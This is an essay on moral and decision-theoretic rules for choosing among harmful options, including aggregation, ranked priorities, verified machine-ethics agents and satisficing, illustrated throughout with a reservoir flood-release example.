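The best-known moral argument for limiting the worst harm comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Heavy equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would mean turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, which would interrupt a World Cup match that a great many people are watching. If the rescuers wait an hour for the match to end, his injury won't get worse, but the shocks will continue. Scanlon thinks they should rescue him immediately, however many people are watching.

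His reason is that moral objections have to come from individuals. Jones has a very strong objection to being left there for an hour, while each viewer has only a weak objection to missing part of a match. The viewers can't pool their objections into a strong one, because no single person suffers the total. A weighted sum gives the opposite answer once the audience is large enough.

Scanlon's argument concerns the largest harm to any one person, whereas the reservoir table records harms to values. A 9 for livelihoods could mean that a few families lose their farms for good, or that thousands of people each lose a month's income. If a score rises with the number of people affected, a 6 for safety might still include somebody's death. Split could then harm the worst-off person as much as Hold does, and harm the farmers more. Scanlon's argument therefore supports choosing Split only if the scores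 reflect the harm to the worst-affected person in each group.

Critics object that numbers do matter. In the easy case, a boat can reach either one drowning swimmer or five. Applied to people, minimax treats the two choices as tied because someone dies either way. Leximin does better because it breaks the tie by comparing the second-largest harm, which is another death if the boat saves the one and no harm at all if it saves the five. In the hard case, the harms are slightly unequal. Suppose the boat can save either one person from death or a thousand people from injuries that would leave them bedridden for life. Death is worse than being bedridden, so minimax and leximin both require saving the one. Many people who agree with Scanlon about Jones find this very hard to accept.

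A series of small steps can extend the objection. It seems worse for a great many people to suffer one harm than for a few to suffer a slightly greater one. If that is true at every step from death down to a headache, and "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, then enough headaches are worse than a death. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must find a step where the comparison fails or deny that "worse than" carries over.

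Alex Voorhoeve proposes an intermediate view in "How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?" (2014). On his view, rescuers should add up people's claims to help, weighted by strength, but leave out any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim on the other side. He determines which claims are too weak by considering what people may do when their own interests are at stake. A person may save themselves from being bedridden for life instead of saving a stranger from death, but may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache. Claims to avoid being bedridden for life therefore count against a death, and enough of them can outweigh it, but claims to avoid a headache don't count, however many there are.

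A similar cut-off would fix the case where small benefits to boating and nine other minor values outweighed a severe harm to safety, since each benefit was tiny beside that harm. Split would still score worst, however. If the operator ignores every harm less than half as large as the biggest one in the table and adds the rest with equal weights, the harm scores are 9 for Release, 8 for Hold and 12 for Split.

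On this view, the choice between two groups can also depend, awkwardly, on whether a third needs help. Suppose losing a finger is serious enough to count against being bedridden but not against death. Then a thousand bedridden people outweigh one death, and a million lost fingers outweigh the thousand bedridden people, but one death outweighs any number of lost fingers. When all three groups need help, the lost fingers do not count, so the rescuers should help the thousand. If the dying person cannot be reached, they should help the million instead. Voorhoeve accepts this result, and some people will find it easier to believe than either alternative, but it means rescuers cannot rank groups two at a time.

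### Comparing the strongest pros and cons

Many people who can't put numbers on their reasons can still sort them by importance. *On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features* (Dubois, Fargier and Bonnefon, 2008) studies rules for choosing on that basis. Each reason is a pro or a con with a level of importance, and the levels are far apart. A group of reasons is as important as its most important member, so no number of weak reasons adds up to a strong one.

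These rules need a neutral point that separates the pros from the cons. An ordinary preference order doesn't have one. It can rank Split above Late split without showing whether either is good or bad in itself, and Dubois and colleagues point out that the best available choice is sometimes still harmful. The usual numerical scales don't supply a neutral point either, because their zero can be anywhere. Without a fixed zero, nobody can tell whether a feature counts for or against an option.

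Their simplest rule compares pros and cons separately. Option A is at least as good as option B if A's strongest pro is at least as important as B's and A's strongest con is no more important than B's. In one of their examples, Lucy can spend the summer at home or at her brother's magnificent estate on the Riviera, where the only drawback is a mildly annoying sister-in-law. The estate has a stronger pro than staying at home, but it also has a stronger con, since staying at home has none. The rule therefore can't rank the two options, though most people would choose the estate.

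A better rule puts pros and cons on the same scale of importance and treats a con of B as a reason for A. Let A<sup>+</sup> and A<sup>−</sup> be the pros and cons of A, and let OM, for order of magnitude, be the importance of the strongest reason in a group. Then A is at least as good as B if and only if

OM(A<sup>+</sup> ∪ B<sup>−</sup>) ≥ OM(B<sup>+</sup> ∪ A<sup>−</sup>)

Lucy now goes to the Riviera. When there are only cons, this rule reduces to comparing the worst con of each option, which is minimax with levels in place of scores. It also shares minimax's weakness, which is that lesser considerations can't break a tie. Suppose Luka is choosing between two very expensive gyms, one of which is also inconveniently located and has a squash court that he might never use. The price is the strongest reason on both sides, so the gyms tie and the location makes no difference.

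The rule that Dubois and colleagues favour fixes this by counting. The agent starts at the most important level and subtracts each option's cons from its pros, then does the same at each level below. It chooses by the first level where the results differ. For Luka, the prices cancel out, so the agent rejects the badly located gym because of its location.

The paper's hardest example is Luc, who is choosing between two holidays. The first has one strong pro (beautiful landscapes) and two strong cons (it is expensive and the airline has a terrible reputation). The second has one strong con (the region is undemocratic) and three weak pros (a tennis court, a pool and a disco). The rule first subtracts strong cons from strong pros, which gives minus one for both holidays, so Luc chooses the second for its weak pros. The paper proves that this is the only rule that agrees with the strongest-reason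 rule whenever that rule gives a clear verdict, ranks all options consistently, ignores reasons that both options share, and keeps the original order of importance among single reasons.

The counting rule also describes fairly well how people choose. The paper reports that it correctly predicted nearly 80% of about 2,000 decisions collected in experiments, and that it agreed with each participant's choices more often than the other rules did. When the strongest-reason rule gave a clear preference, people very rarely went against it. These results are evidence that people often decide by cancelling reasons of similar weight. They don't show that people should decide this way, and a rule that fits everyday choices well could still be dangerous in a flood.

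In the reservoir case, the result depends almost entirely on where the levels begin. Suppose the operator calls any harm score above 5 a serious con and anything lower a minor one. Release and Hold then have one serious con each and Split has two, so Split loses to both. If only scores above 6 are serious, Split has no serious con and wins. Moving the neutral point also changes the result. If Hold is the neutral point and only scores above 6 are serious, Release has one serious pro and one serious con, Split and Late split each have one minor pro and one minor con, and Hold has neither. All four options tie, even Late split, which is a pointless delay. An operator who uses this method to avoid disputes over numbers will probably still have to argue about where each level begins.

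### Choosing the least unethical plan

Ranked concerns are easy to write down and check, which helps explain why researchers have used them in autonomous machines. An early system, described in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), selects among plans according to a given ethical policy. Dennis and Fisher explain in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) that the agent, called Ethan, is meant for exceptional circumstances in which its normal routines no longer apply. A separate planner then proposes plans and labels each one with the ethical principles it would violate, and Ethan only ranks the plans.

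Dennis (2023), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, ranks plans in three steps. A plan that violates some concern is worse than a plan that violates none. If both plans violate concerns, the agent sets aside the ones they share and compares the most serious one left on each side. If those are equally serious, the plan that violates more concerns is worse. If the agent didn't set aside shared concerns, a serious harm that can't be avoided would hide every lesser difference between the plans, as the price did with Luka's gyms. The last step is cruder because, as worded, it makes a plan with three violations worse than a plan with two even if its extra violations are trivial and the other plan's second violation is nearly as bad as its first.

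In the aircraft example, an uncrewed aircraft can turn left, turn right or continue. Turning left damages the aircraft and some airport hardware. Turning right damages the aircraft and risks hitting people. Continuing risks a collision with a crewed aircraft. Since both turns damage the aircraft, turning left is better than turning right because damaging hardware is less serious than endangering people. Turning left is also better than continuing because damaging the aircraft and some hardware is less serious than endangering a crew, so the aircraft turns left.

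In another scenario, the aircraft has to make an emergency landing. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, rank harm to property as the least serious, followed by harm to the aircraft itself, to animals, and to people. The aircraft may be able to land in an empty field, on an empty public road, in a field with overhead power lines, or in a field with people in it. It should take the empty field if it can, and avoid the people if it can. The road and the power lines tie, because both only risk damage to property. The ranking ignores the amount of damage, so a cracked road surface and a blackout count the same.

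The researchers proved their main result by model checking, in which a program explores every possible run of another program, and they gave the agent every combination of violated concerns. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour (2015)* summarises the result as a proof that the agent never carries out a plan it knows to be unethical unless it has no ethical plan, and that it then chooses the "least unethical" one. The proof covers only what the agent knows, so the aircraft can still land on the people in the field if its sensors miss them.

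Verifiability is also Dennis and Fisher's main argument against balancing several objectives with standard optimisation methods, which they think make a system's choices harder to inspect and check. One robot they describe used a weighted sum of distances from danger. Researchers had to replace the sum with logical rules about how severe an outcome was and whether a human or the robot suffered it before they could verify the robot. Being easier to verify is an advantage of ranking concerns, but designers may be tempted to choose a ranking for that reason when the situation calls for a trade-off.

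A later robot used Asimov's three laws, from science fiction, as a test ethical code, although its designers acknowledged the laws' shortcomings. The robot gives first priority to keeping humans away from danger, then to obeying orders, then to its own safety. Like other lexical rankings, this one allows no trade-offs, so the robot should accept any damage to itself to keep a person very slightly further from a hazard. Dennis and Fisher verified that it chose a task that broke the third law only when every other task broke the first or second. They add that this did not show whether the laws matched the values of the people concerned.

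In one example, a smart home had to get people out of a fire in the dark. Turning the lights on scored −1 because it used electricity, and getting people to safety scored +10. The system followed a version of the doctrine of double effect, under which a bad consequence may never be the means to a good one. Turning on the lights counted as a bad consequence, and people needed the lights to see their way out, so the house did not attempt an evacuation. Following the rule meant giving up ten points of safety to avoid losing one point for electricity. The researchers couldn't agree on a fix, though they were moving towards counting the electricity use as a later effect of the lights, so that it would no longer be a means of escape.

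*Formal Raising (2026)* applies the idea of verified ethical choice throughout an AI system's development, which it calls raising, rather than only when the system picks a plan. It adds an order of priorities that users can configure, so that the system can settle conflicts between principles and explain the result. It cites other recent work, including a logic of obligations over time by Priya and Rao, who tested it on loan prediction and on COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. It also cites a study by Ghosh and Smith that allows for changing surroundings and several agents and uses a drone as its example. A configurable order makes a bad ranking easier to correct, but somebody still has to decide which principle goes first, and a proof that the system follows the order can't help them decide.

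### Values that a plan either satisfies or violates

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) defines a value as a statement about how events should unfold, such as "never do anything dangerous", which a plan either satisfies or doesn't. The paper says an agent faces a moral conflict when no plan of any length satisfies all its values, even if some of them, such as not leaving doors open, have nothing to do with morality.

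An agent whose values conflict has to give up some of them, but giving up more than necessary seems wasteful. A first approach is therefore to consider only sets of values that one plan can satisfy together and to which no other value can be added. Like dominance, this leaves too many candidates. If a robot can either avoid killing humans or avoid leaving the door open, but not both, each value on its own is such a set. Counting values doesn't help, because each set has one.

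Values are therefore sorted into layers of priority. The agent compares two plans on the top layer and moves down only if both satisfy exactly the same values there. At the first layer where they differ, one plan is better if it satisfies every value the other does and at least one more. In a second version of the ranking, the plan that satisfies more values in that layer is better.

The paper's example is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds somebody in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound a loud horn, which is annoying and, near the operating theatre, dangerous. Its first value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to annoy anyone. Its goals are to arrive and to arrive without delay. A setting called the degree of morality fixes where the goals rank among the values. If the goals rank last, the robot asks politely. For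 an urgent delivery, the designers can rank the goals above not annoying anyone, and the robot uses the horn. Near the theatre it asks in either case, because avoiding danger still ranks first. The paper advises against ever ranking the goals above avoiding danger.

This design keeps explanations short because a single value or set of values decides between any two plans that the ranking separates. Comparing two plans is also quick, but finding out whether a conflict or a better plan exists is as hard as general planning problems that can take impractically long to solve. The system had not yet been tested on a robot, and it assumes one agent in a known world where the effects of actions are certain.

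They also admit that the system is less able to express values that a plan satisfies by degrees. This is a serious limitation for the reservoir operator, who has to turn each column into a yes-or-no question to use it. If a plan protects a value only when its harm score is 2 or lower, Release protects safety, Hold protects livelihoods and Split protects neither. Split then loses to both under any order of priority, and ties with Late split. If the cutoff is 6 instead, Split protects both values and there is no conflict to resolve.

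## Accepting an option that is good enough

With a cutoff of 6 on each value, Split is acceptable, and the operator can choose it without weighing safety against livelihoods or putting either first. In 1956 Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", for choosing an option because it meets a standard, even if it isn't the best. Simon thought that people often lack the information to find the best option, or would need an impossibly long calculation, so they look for one that is good enough.

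The search has four steps:

1. Set an aspiration level, which is the standard at which an option counts as good enough.
2. Examine the options one at a time.
3. Choose the first option that meets the level, and stop looking.
4. If nothing has met the level after a certain time, change the level and carry on.

Florian Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer found this pattern among used-car dealers. A dealer sells to the first customer who will pay the asking price, so the asking price is the aspiration level. Most of the 628 dealers in their analysis started in the middle of the price range for similar cars and cut the price by about 3% if the car hadn't sold after 24 days. About a fifth set a low price and didn't change it.

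### Saving time and settling for less

The operator has a good reason to stop searching early, because the water keeps rising during the search for a better plan. If 30 of 300 possible gate settings are acceptable and the operator checks them in random order, finding an acceptable one takes about ten checks on average. To identify the best setting, the operator would have to check all 300.

Somebody who wants the best result overall can agree with this, because delay is a cost like any other. Suppose the operator measures total harm on a scale from 0 to 10, thinks each unchecked setting is equally likely to fall anywhere on it, and expects each check to add c points of harm through delay. The best setting so far has a total of x. The next setting has a chance of x/10 of being better, and if it is better, it improves the total by x/2 on average. Another check is therefore worthwhile only if

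(x/10) × (x/2) = x²/20 > c

If c is 0.2, the operator should stop at the first setting that totals 2 or less. If the water is rising faster and c is 0.8, a total of 4 or less is good enough. This operator is maximising and also following Simon's procedure, with an aspiration level that depends on how much harm delay does.

Real operators will rarely know c, and working it out also takes time. The reservoir table describes a very simplified world. In his Nobel lecture, Simon said that people can find either the best solution for a simplified world or a satisfactory one for a more realistic world.

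A more controversial kind of satisficing is choosing an option because it is good enough, even when a better one is known and available. In *Is Genuine Satisficing Rational?*, Henden (2007) contrasts the common view, that people may sometimes choose an option they judge good enough without knowing that it is the best, with a more radical one. Chappell, in *Willpower Satisficing*, attributes to the philosopher Michael Slote the radical view that it can be rational to pick a worse option gratuitously. An operator who had both plans ready, knew that Split was better, and still chose Late split because it was good enough would be satisficing in this sense. The operator couldn't justify the choice as a way to save time or effort on searching, because the search was already over.

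A person can also accept less than the best for a good reason. The philosopher Chris Tucker describes Suzy, who cares little about getting as much good as she can and is happy with whatever gets her what she really wants. Mary does care about getting more good, but sometimes accepts less because of a countervailing reason. Only Suzy is a satisficer in Tucker's terms. An operator who rejects the plan with the best outcome because of a promise to the farmers is like Mary.

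### Setting a limit for each value

The operator can set a separate limit for each value, on the idea that some values need only be satisfied up to a point. A limit of 7 on each value admits Split and Late split and excludes Release and Hold. The operator doesn't need a rate of exchange between the values, or even common units. For example, the limits could be that no house floods above the ground floor and no farm loses more than one harvest.

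Under Simon's procedure, the operator then chooses the first acceptable plan they examine. If that is Late split, they stop there and start hours late for no reason. The operator could rule out dominated options beforehand, but checking every option against every other uses up the time satisficing was supposed to save. Checking each acceptable plan only against obvious variations of itself, such as the same plan started now, would take less time.

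The result depends heavily on the limits. With a limit of 8, Hold also passes, and with a limit of 9, every option does. With limits of 2 for safety and 9 for livelihoods, only Release passes. As with the minimax weights, an official can choose any undominated option first and then set the limits to match its harm scores, so the limits need a separate justification.

One possible justification for a threshold is need. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (Tamatsukuri and Takahashi, 2018) gives the example of an animal that must find food about once every two days to survive, so its aspiration level for a feeding ground should be a success rate of at least one half. Similarly, the limit on harm to livelihoods could be the largest loss from which a farm can recover. A limit based on need isn't arbitrary, but every option may fail to meet it.

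### When no option passes

If the limit on harm to each value is 5, no option is acceptable. Release does too much harm to livelihoods, Hold does too much to safety, and both versions of Split do too much to each.

When no option is good enough, one simple response is to choose at random. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi study this in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. Their agent repeatedly chooses among several actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0 with a probability the agent doesn't know. Under their "policy satisficing", the agent picks the action with the highest average reward so far if that average exceeds the aspiration level, and otherwise picks an action at random.

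This is a poor rule for a flood. It gives Late split the same chance of being chosen as every other plan, and the expected harms, 5.5 to safety and 5.75 to livelihoods, are both worse than those from tossing a coin between Release and Hold. A learning agent has more reason to choose at random, because it can use what it learns from each attempt in later ones. The reservoir operator already knows what every plan will do and gets only one attempt.

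Tamatsukuri and Takahashi also analyse a rule that explores less blindly. It gives each action a value of

n<sub>i</sub>(E<sub>i</sub> − R)

where n<sub>i</sub> is the number of times the agent has tried the action, E<sub>i</sub> is its average reward and R is the aspiration level. The agent chooses the action with the highest value. In their example, one action has an average of 0.4 after seven tries and another has an average of 0.6 after two. If R is 0.7, both fall short, with values of −2.1 and −0.2, so the agent tries the less familiar action again. If R is 0.3, both pass, with values of 0.7 and 0.6, and the agent sticks with the familiar one even though its average is lower. They prove that the agent eventually settles on satisfactory actions, provided that at least one exists.

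*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) explains what happens when no option is good enough. It shows that a satisficing rule amounts to estimating each action's reward as a weighted average of its observed record and the aspiration level, the reward that counts as good enough. The weight on the record is the action's share of all the tries so far. The estimate for a neglected action therefore drifts back towards the aspiration level, although the agent hasn't forgotten anything. If no action can reach that level, each one looks worse when the agent tries it and better when the agent leaves it alone, so the agent never settles on one.

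They tested this in 1,000 simulations with eight actions and an aspiration level of 1, which only an action that gave a reward every time could meet. The agent's regret, meaning the expected reward it lost by not always choosing the best action, grew at a constant rate. A second version of the agent had lower regret. As evidence against the other actions built up, it lowered its aspiration level towards the best average reward it had seen. This supports the last step of Simon's procedure, at least for agents that choose repeatedly. The earlier guarantee of finite regret assumes a fixed level, so it doesn't automatically cover the second version.

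The operator could explore only by looking for options that aren't in the table, such as the disused quarry. That is sensible while there is time. But refusing to act until some plan meets the limits means leaving the gates shut, which is the Hold option.

Another response is to require the operator to choose the best available option when none meets the standard, as in a version of satisficing that Chappell mentions. With equal weights, the operator would then choose Hold. But under this rule, a slightly stricter standard for safety can make the town less safe. With limits of 6, only Split passes, and it does 6 points of harm to safety. If both limits are tightened to 5.9, no option passes, so the operator falls back on the weighted sum and chooses Hold, which does 8 points of harm to safety.

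The operator could instead raise both limits by the same amount until an option passes. Split passes first, when both limits reach 6. If the limits start out equal, this method always gives the minimax choice, because an option passes once the shared limit reaches its largest harm. Unequal starting limits may give a different choice. With limits of 2 for safety and 6 for livelihoods, Release passes first, after an increase of 3, while Split needs an increase of 4 and Hold needs 6.

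Finally, the operator can keep the limits and choose the option that exceeds them by the smallest total amount. Operations researchers call this goal programming. The table shows the total excess for several limits, each applied to both values.

| Option | Limit 0 | Limit 3 | Limit 4 | Limit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Hold | 9 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Split | 12 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
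| Late split | 14 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

With a limit of 0, every point of harm counts as excess, so the total excess is the equally weighted sum of the harms, and Hold wins. Hold still wins at 3 and ties with Split at 4. Above 4, Split wins, as it does under minimax. The limit can therefore affect which option the operator chooses even when no option meets it. A town council that sets an ambitious limit of 3 will get a different plan from one that sets a limit of 5.

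With separate limits, nobody has to compare the two columns as long as at least one option meets the limits. If none does, adding the excesses or raising the limits together brings back the problem of comparing different units.

Satisficing needs a second rule exactly when no option is good enough. That rule then determines the choice, so it must provide either a way to find the least bad option or a reason not to look for one.

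### Slote's defence of taking less

Moral philosophers disagree about whether "good enough" could also be a standard for right action. Consequentialism judges acts by their outcomes, and its usual form requires the act with the best outcome. This requirement is so demanding that, as Slater points out in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!*, it would make going to the cinema or buying a spare pair of shoes wrong whenever the time or money could do more good elsewhere. In 1984, Slote proposed a more moderate view called satisficing consequentialism, which permits an act if its outcome is either the best available or good enough.

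In one of Slote's cases, a hotel manager finds a poor family stranded outside in a broken-down car. She offers them a free cabin, and goes down the list only until she finds one in good repair and large enough. She seems to have acted well, although there may have been a better cabin further down. But reading the whole list takes time, so a maximiser might also have stopped there, which makes the case less radical than it looks.

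In another case, someone at work in the afternoon is neither hungry nor completely full. They would enjoy one of the free snacks within reach, but they are content as they are and don't take one. The better option is already available, so they are not cutting a search short. Slote, in his Tanner lecture *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, admits that his view must seem bizarre at first to anyone used to the philosophical tradition. He hopes ordinary examples will show that people can rationally reject what is better for them in favour of what is good enough.

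Philip Pettit replied that taking less than the best needs a reason. Being good enough can't by itself be that reason, he argued, because the better option is good enough too. Slote denies that a rational person must always take the better option unless something counts against it.

Slote can reasonably say that a person who goes without the snack isn't irrational, since they lose only a small pleasure of their own. But that doesn't show that an operator may choose Late split, because the residents and farmers bear the extra harm and haven't agreed to it. Tim Mulgan made a related objection in 1993, arguing that Slote relied on a mistaken analogy between rationality and morality.

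Thomas Hurka distinguished two versions of the standard in 1990. In the absolute version, an outcome is good enough if it reaches a fixed level, whatever else was possible. In the comparative version, it is good enough if it is close enough to the best available outcome. When every option harms some value, all of them may fall below the fixed level, but the comparative version always allows at least one, because the best option is close enough to itself.

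To use the comparative version, however, the operator has to know which option is best. With equal weights, Hold has the lowest total, 4.5. If the operator accepts any total up to 50% above the lowest, the limit is 6.75 and only Late split fails. But this result depends on the baseline. If totals are measured from Hold, the lowest is 0, so the limit is also 0 and only Hold passes. A fixed margin avoids this problem. With a margin of two points, only Late split fails, whichever baseline is used.

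Comparing options on one value at a time can still leave the operator with no acceptable option. The lowest harm to each value is 1, so a rule that accepts only options within four points of the lowest on both values limits harm to 5 on each, and no option meets both limits.

### Preventing a better outcome for no reason

Mulgan devised the best-known counterexample to satisficing consequentialism. A trolley carrying ten people is heading for a cliff. A bystander can stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag onto the track, which harms nobody, or by shooting a man called Bob so that his body falls in the way. Shooting Bob saves ten people and kills one, so it achieves roughly 90% of the good that pushing the sandbag would. If 90% is good enough, satisficing consequentialism permits the bystander to shoot Bob.

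A maximising consequentialist also has to defend some killings, but can say that they lead to the best outcome. Slater notes that a satisficer who permits shooting Bob can't say this, because using the sandbag would have been better by the satisficer's own standard.

Ben Bradley generalised the objection in 2006. He argued that a view with a threshold for outcomes permits people to prevent a better outcome for no reason, as long as what remains is good enough. To illustrate this with Late split, suppose we change the story so that the gates are on a timer and will carry out Split if nobody touches them. The operator delays the timer by several hours for no reason, which turns Split into Late split. If a limit of 7 on each value is the only test, the operator has done nothing wrong.

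Bradley rejects the premise that an act is permissible if its outcome is good enough. According to Slater, one of the versions Bradley considers escapes the objection, because it permits a worse outcome only when the better one would require some sacrifice from the agent. Bradley rejects that version because it permits selfish acts that seem obviously wrong.

The natural repair would be to forbid any act when a better alternative is available at no extra sacrifice. If only the goodness of the outcome counts, this turns satisficing back into maximising, because every option except the best has a better alternative and there is nothing else to sacrifice. But the repair works well for the operator, who has two values and no agreed rate for trading one against the other. With a limit of 8 and a ban on dominated options, Split and Hold remain. An operator who picks either isn't preventing a better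 outcome for no reason, because nobody has shown which of the two is better. Bradley's objection is therefore much weaker against this kind of satisficing.

Jason Rogers defended satisficing consequentialism in 2010. According to Chappell, Rogers keeps the traditional threshold for outcomes and adds further conditions to deal with Bradley's cases. Rogers therefore rejects the premise that a theory with such a threshold must permit people to prevent good for no reason. Chappell says only that he would prefer a more elegant solution. This mild complaint wouldn't matter much if the added conditions gave the right answers.

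### Limiting the effort that morality can require

Chappell thinks the threshold is in the wrong place. People turned to satisficing because doing the best can be too much to ask, and a threshold for outcomes doesn't measure how much morality asks of anyone. A very good outcome may take no trouble at all, and a barely acceptable one may take heroic effort. Chappell therefore rejects the premise that "good enough" refers to a level of good in the outcome. His view sets a ceiling, X, on the effort of will that morality can require:

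Let X be some amount of effort. An act is permissible if and only if its outcome is at least as good as that of every alternative that takes either no more than X or no more effort than the act itself.

People must put in at least effort X and do as much good as they can with the effort they put in. This rules out resetting the timer, since leaving it alone takes no more effort and gives a better outcome. It also rules out shooting Bob if pushing the sandbag is equally easy.

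Chappell uses "effort" to mean willpower, so physical exertion and loss of welfare do not count in themselves. He compares two people who could give the same share of their savings to charity. One has never considered it and would have to set up the payment. The other set it up while sleepwalking, got used to the idea in a dream, and only has to refrain from cancelling it. Both would lose the same amount of money, but the first faces a harder demand. Similarly, regular exercise is hard for a lazy person even though it is good for them.

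Chappell sets the ceiling on required effort by asking when blame is appropriate. The ceiling is the effort a particular person must be willing to make to show enough concern for others. Treating others decently takes more effort for a selfish person than for a kind one, so the selfish person has a higher ceiling and can't use selfishness as an excuse. This gives the ceiling a justification that Slote's threshold lacked, but only if people can tell when somebody deserves blame before they know whether the act was wrong. Many people would think that they have to know whether the act was wrong first. Chappell argues that blame is the easier concept to grasp, but admits that this isn't decisive.

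He considers a different objection the most serious. Training for a marathon takes willpower, and that willpower could nearly always do more good elsewhere, so his view seems to forbid the training. He replies that giving up every personal project for life would take much more effort than giving up one. He calls this reply promising but not conclusive, and adds that people who could easily devote all their efforts to moral goals should do so.

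Slater argues that Chappell's view is too strict in some cases and too permissive in others. In an earlier paper he described someone who takes their mother out for a meal, although they could permissibly have done nothing. They choose their own favourite restaurant over hers, which produces slightly less total happiness. If both restaurants take the same effort, Chappell's view implies that this choice is wrong. Slater accepts that a defender could call it a very minor wrong, and he thinks the cases where the view is too permissive are much worse.

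Slater's cases start from an example by Joe Horton. Two children are about to be crushed by a collapsing building. A passer-by can do nothing, save one child and lose both arms, or save both children and lose both arms. Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so great, but saving only one child seems wrong. Chappell's view implies the same, because saving both takes no more effort than saving one. Slater then supposes that the second child has a cold, which the passer-by would catch, so saving both takes very slightly more effort. On Chappell's view, saving only one is now permissible. In other cases with the same structure, the slightly easier act could include a murder.

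Slater rejects the premise that an act above the ceiling is permissible whenever it does the most good possible for the effort it takes. Rejecting it seems right, and Chappell himself says that nobody may do a little good when slightly more effort would do a huge amount. But that restriction is difficult to write into the theory.

The first approach Slater considers is to compare acts that take roughly the same effort. Suppose that giving anything from £50 to £99 feels about the same to a donor, while £100 feels noticeably harder to give. £50 saves one child, £100 saves two, and each pound in between adds a tiny benefit. The rule then requires the donor to give £99 instead of £50, but doesn't require the last pound that would save the second child. If the donor has to repeat the comparison from each new amount, the required donation may keep rising until it is enormous.

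A more promising repair is to consider how much extra good each extra unit of effort would do. Slater objects with a case in which an agent must lose her legs to reach either the sandbag or the gun, so doing nothing is permissible. She hates Bob so much that walking to the sandbag would take vastly more willpower than walking to the gun. Because of her hatred, using the sandbag would do less extra good for each extra unit of effort, so the rule permits her to shoot him.

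Chappell has a partial answer, because on his view malice raises a person's effort ceiling by as much as it takes to overcome the malice. But if her ceiling rises enough to cover the walk to the sandbag, she has to make that walk and lose her legs, while a bystander who didn't hate Bob could have stayed at home. It would be very strange if hating Bob gave her a duty to sacrifice her legs. Measuring effort by what a typical person would find hard avoids this problem, but Slater thinks it gives up one of the main reasons for considering effort, which was to account for how demands feel to the person who faces them.

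### Comparing the extra good with the extra burden

Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, attributes these problems to the assumption of a fixed ceiling, which he rejects. He leaves open whether burdens are efforts of will or losses of welfare.

Two of Weber's cases suggest that no ceiling could be set at the right level. In the first, he has a spare bunch of flowers that his elderly neighbour would quite like, but the weather is bad and his chair is comfortable. Delivering them would be only slightly burdensome, so Chappell's view requires it. Weber thinks nobody should blame him for staying in, since so little is at stake. In the second, he is stuck on a railway track in front of a full train and can save himself only by blowing it up. Letting the train hit him is about as burdensome as anything could be, yet he seems to have a duty not to blow it up.

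Weber's replacement is a ratio. For two acts a and b, where a has the better outcome and is more burdensome:

BUR(a, b) = (goodness of a − goodness of b) / (burden of a − burden of b)

An act is permissible if it passes two tests. First, no alternative has a better outcome for an equal or smaller burden. Second, for every alternative with a greater burden, the ratio of extra good to extra burden is below a certain threshold.

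Slater illustrates this with artificial numbers. Doing nothing takes no effort and does no good. A second act takes 5 units of effort and does 10 units of good, and a third takes 5.1 units of effort and does 10,000 units of good. Compared with doing nothing, the third act does about 1,961 extra units of good per extra unit of effort (10,000/5.1). Compared with the second act, it does 99,900 (9,990/0.1). With a threshold of 5,000, doing nothing and the third act are both permissible, but the second act is wrong. Someone who is going to make 5 units of effort must therefore make the extra 0.1, which is the answer most people want in the case of the two children.

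This improves on Chappell's view, but it has drawbacks. If each sacrifice in a long series does enough extra good for its extra burden, someone who has to make the first has to make them all. Weber accepts this because he thinks morality's demands have no absolute limit, but it may disappoint people who turned to satisficing to escape very heavy demands. The case of the woman who hates Bob also seems to remain a problem if burdens are efforts of will. Her hatred makes the sandbag much more burdensome for her, so strong enough hatred could bring the ratio of extra good to extra burden below any threshold.

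Neither Chappell's view nor Weber's lets the reservoir operator avoid comparing outcomes. If all four plans take the same effort, both views require the plan with the best outcome, which the operator was already trying to find. They give the operator some freedom only if the plans differ in what they demand of the operator personally. Suppose that opening the gates for Release means crossing the dam on foot in a storm, while Hold means staying indoors. On Chappell's view, whether the operator may choose Hold even if Release has the better outcome depends on whether the crossing takes more willpower than morality can require.

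To apply Weber's ratio, the operator also has to know how much better Release is. Crossing the dam reduces the total harm by 2.5 points if safety has a weight of 0.7, but by only 0.25 if the weight is 0.55. The mayor and the engineers could agree to open the gates without agreeing on a weight, but they may have to agree on one before they can say whether the operator has a duty to cross the dam.

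## Options that cannot be fully ranked

Suppose the operator has thought about Release and Hold for as long as the rising water allows and still can't say which is worse. Nobody has supplied a weight, an order of importance or a limit that the operator accepts. Dominance rules out Late split but doesn't rank Release against Hold.

Sen (2016) argues in *Reason and Justice* that an incomplete ranking can still support a reasoned choice. He distinguishes optimal options from maximal ones, which people often confuse. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other option, and maximal if no other option is better. Every optimal option is maximal, but if an agent has only two options and cannot rank them, even as equally good, both are maximal and neither is optimal.

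If the operator ranks options by dominance alone, Release, Hold and Split are all maximal, because no option in the table dominates them. None of the three is optimal, because none is at least as good as the other two. The operator can therefore follow an instruction to choose "the least bad option" by choosing any of the three.

### Choosing without a best option

Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, illustrates this with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved because it could not decide which of two haystacks to eat. In the usual version the stacks are identical, so both are optimal. In Sen's version one stack was probably larger or more luscious, but the ass couldn't tell which. Each stack was still maximal, meaning that the ass ranked no option above it, and starving was worse than either, so the ass should have gone to one of them. Sen calls the general problem of having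 to choose before one has finished judging "decisional inescapability".

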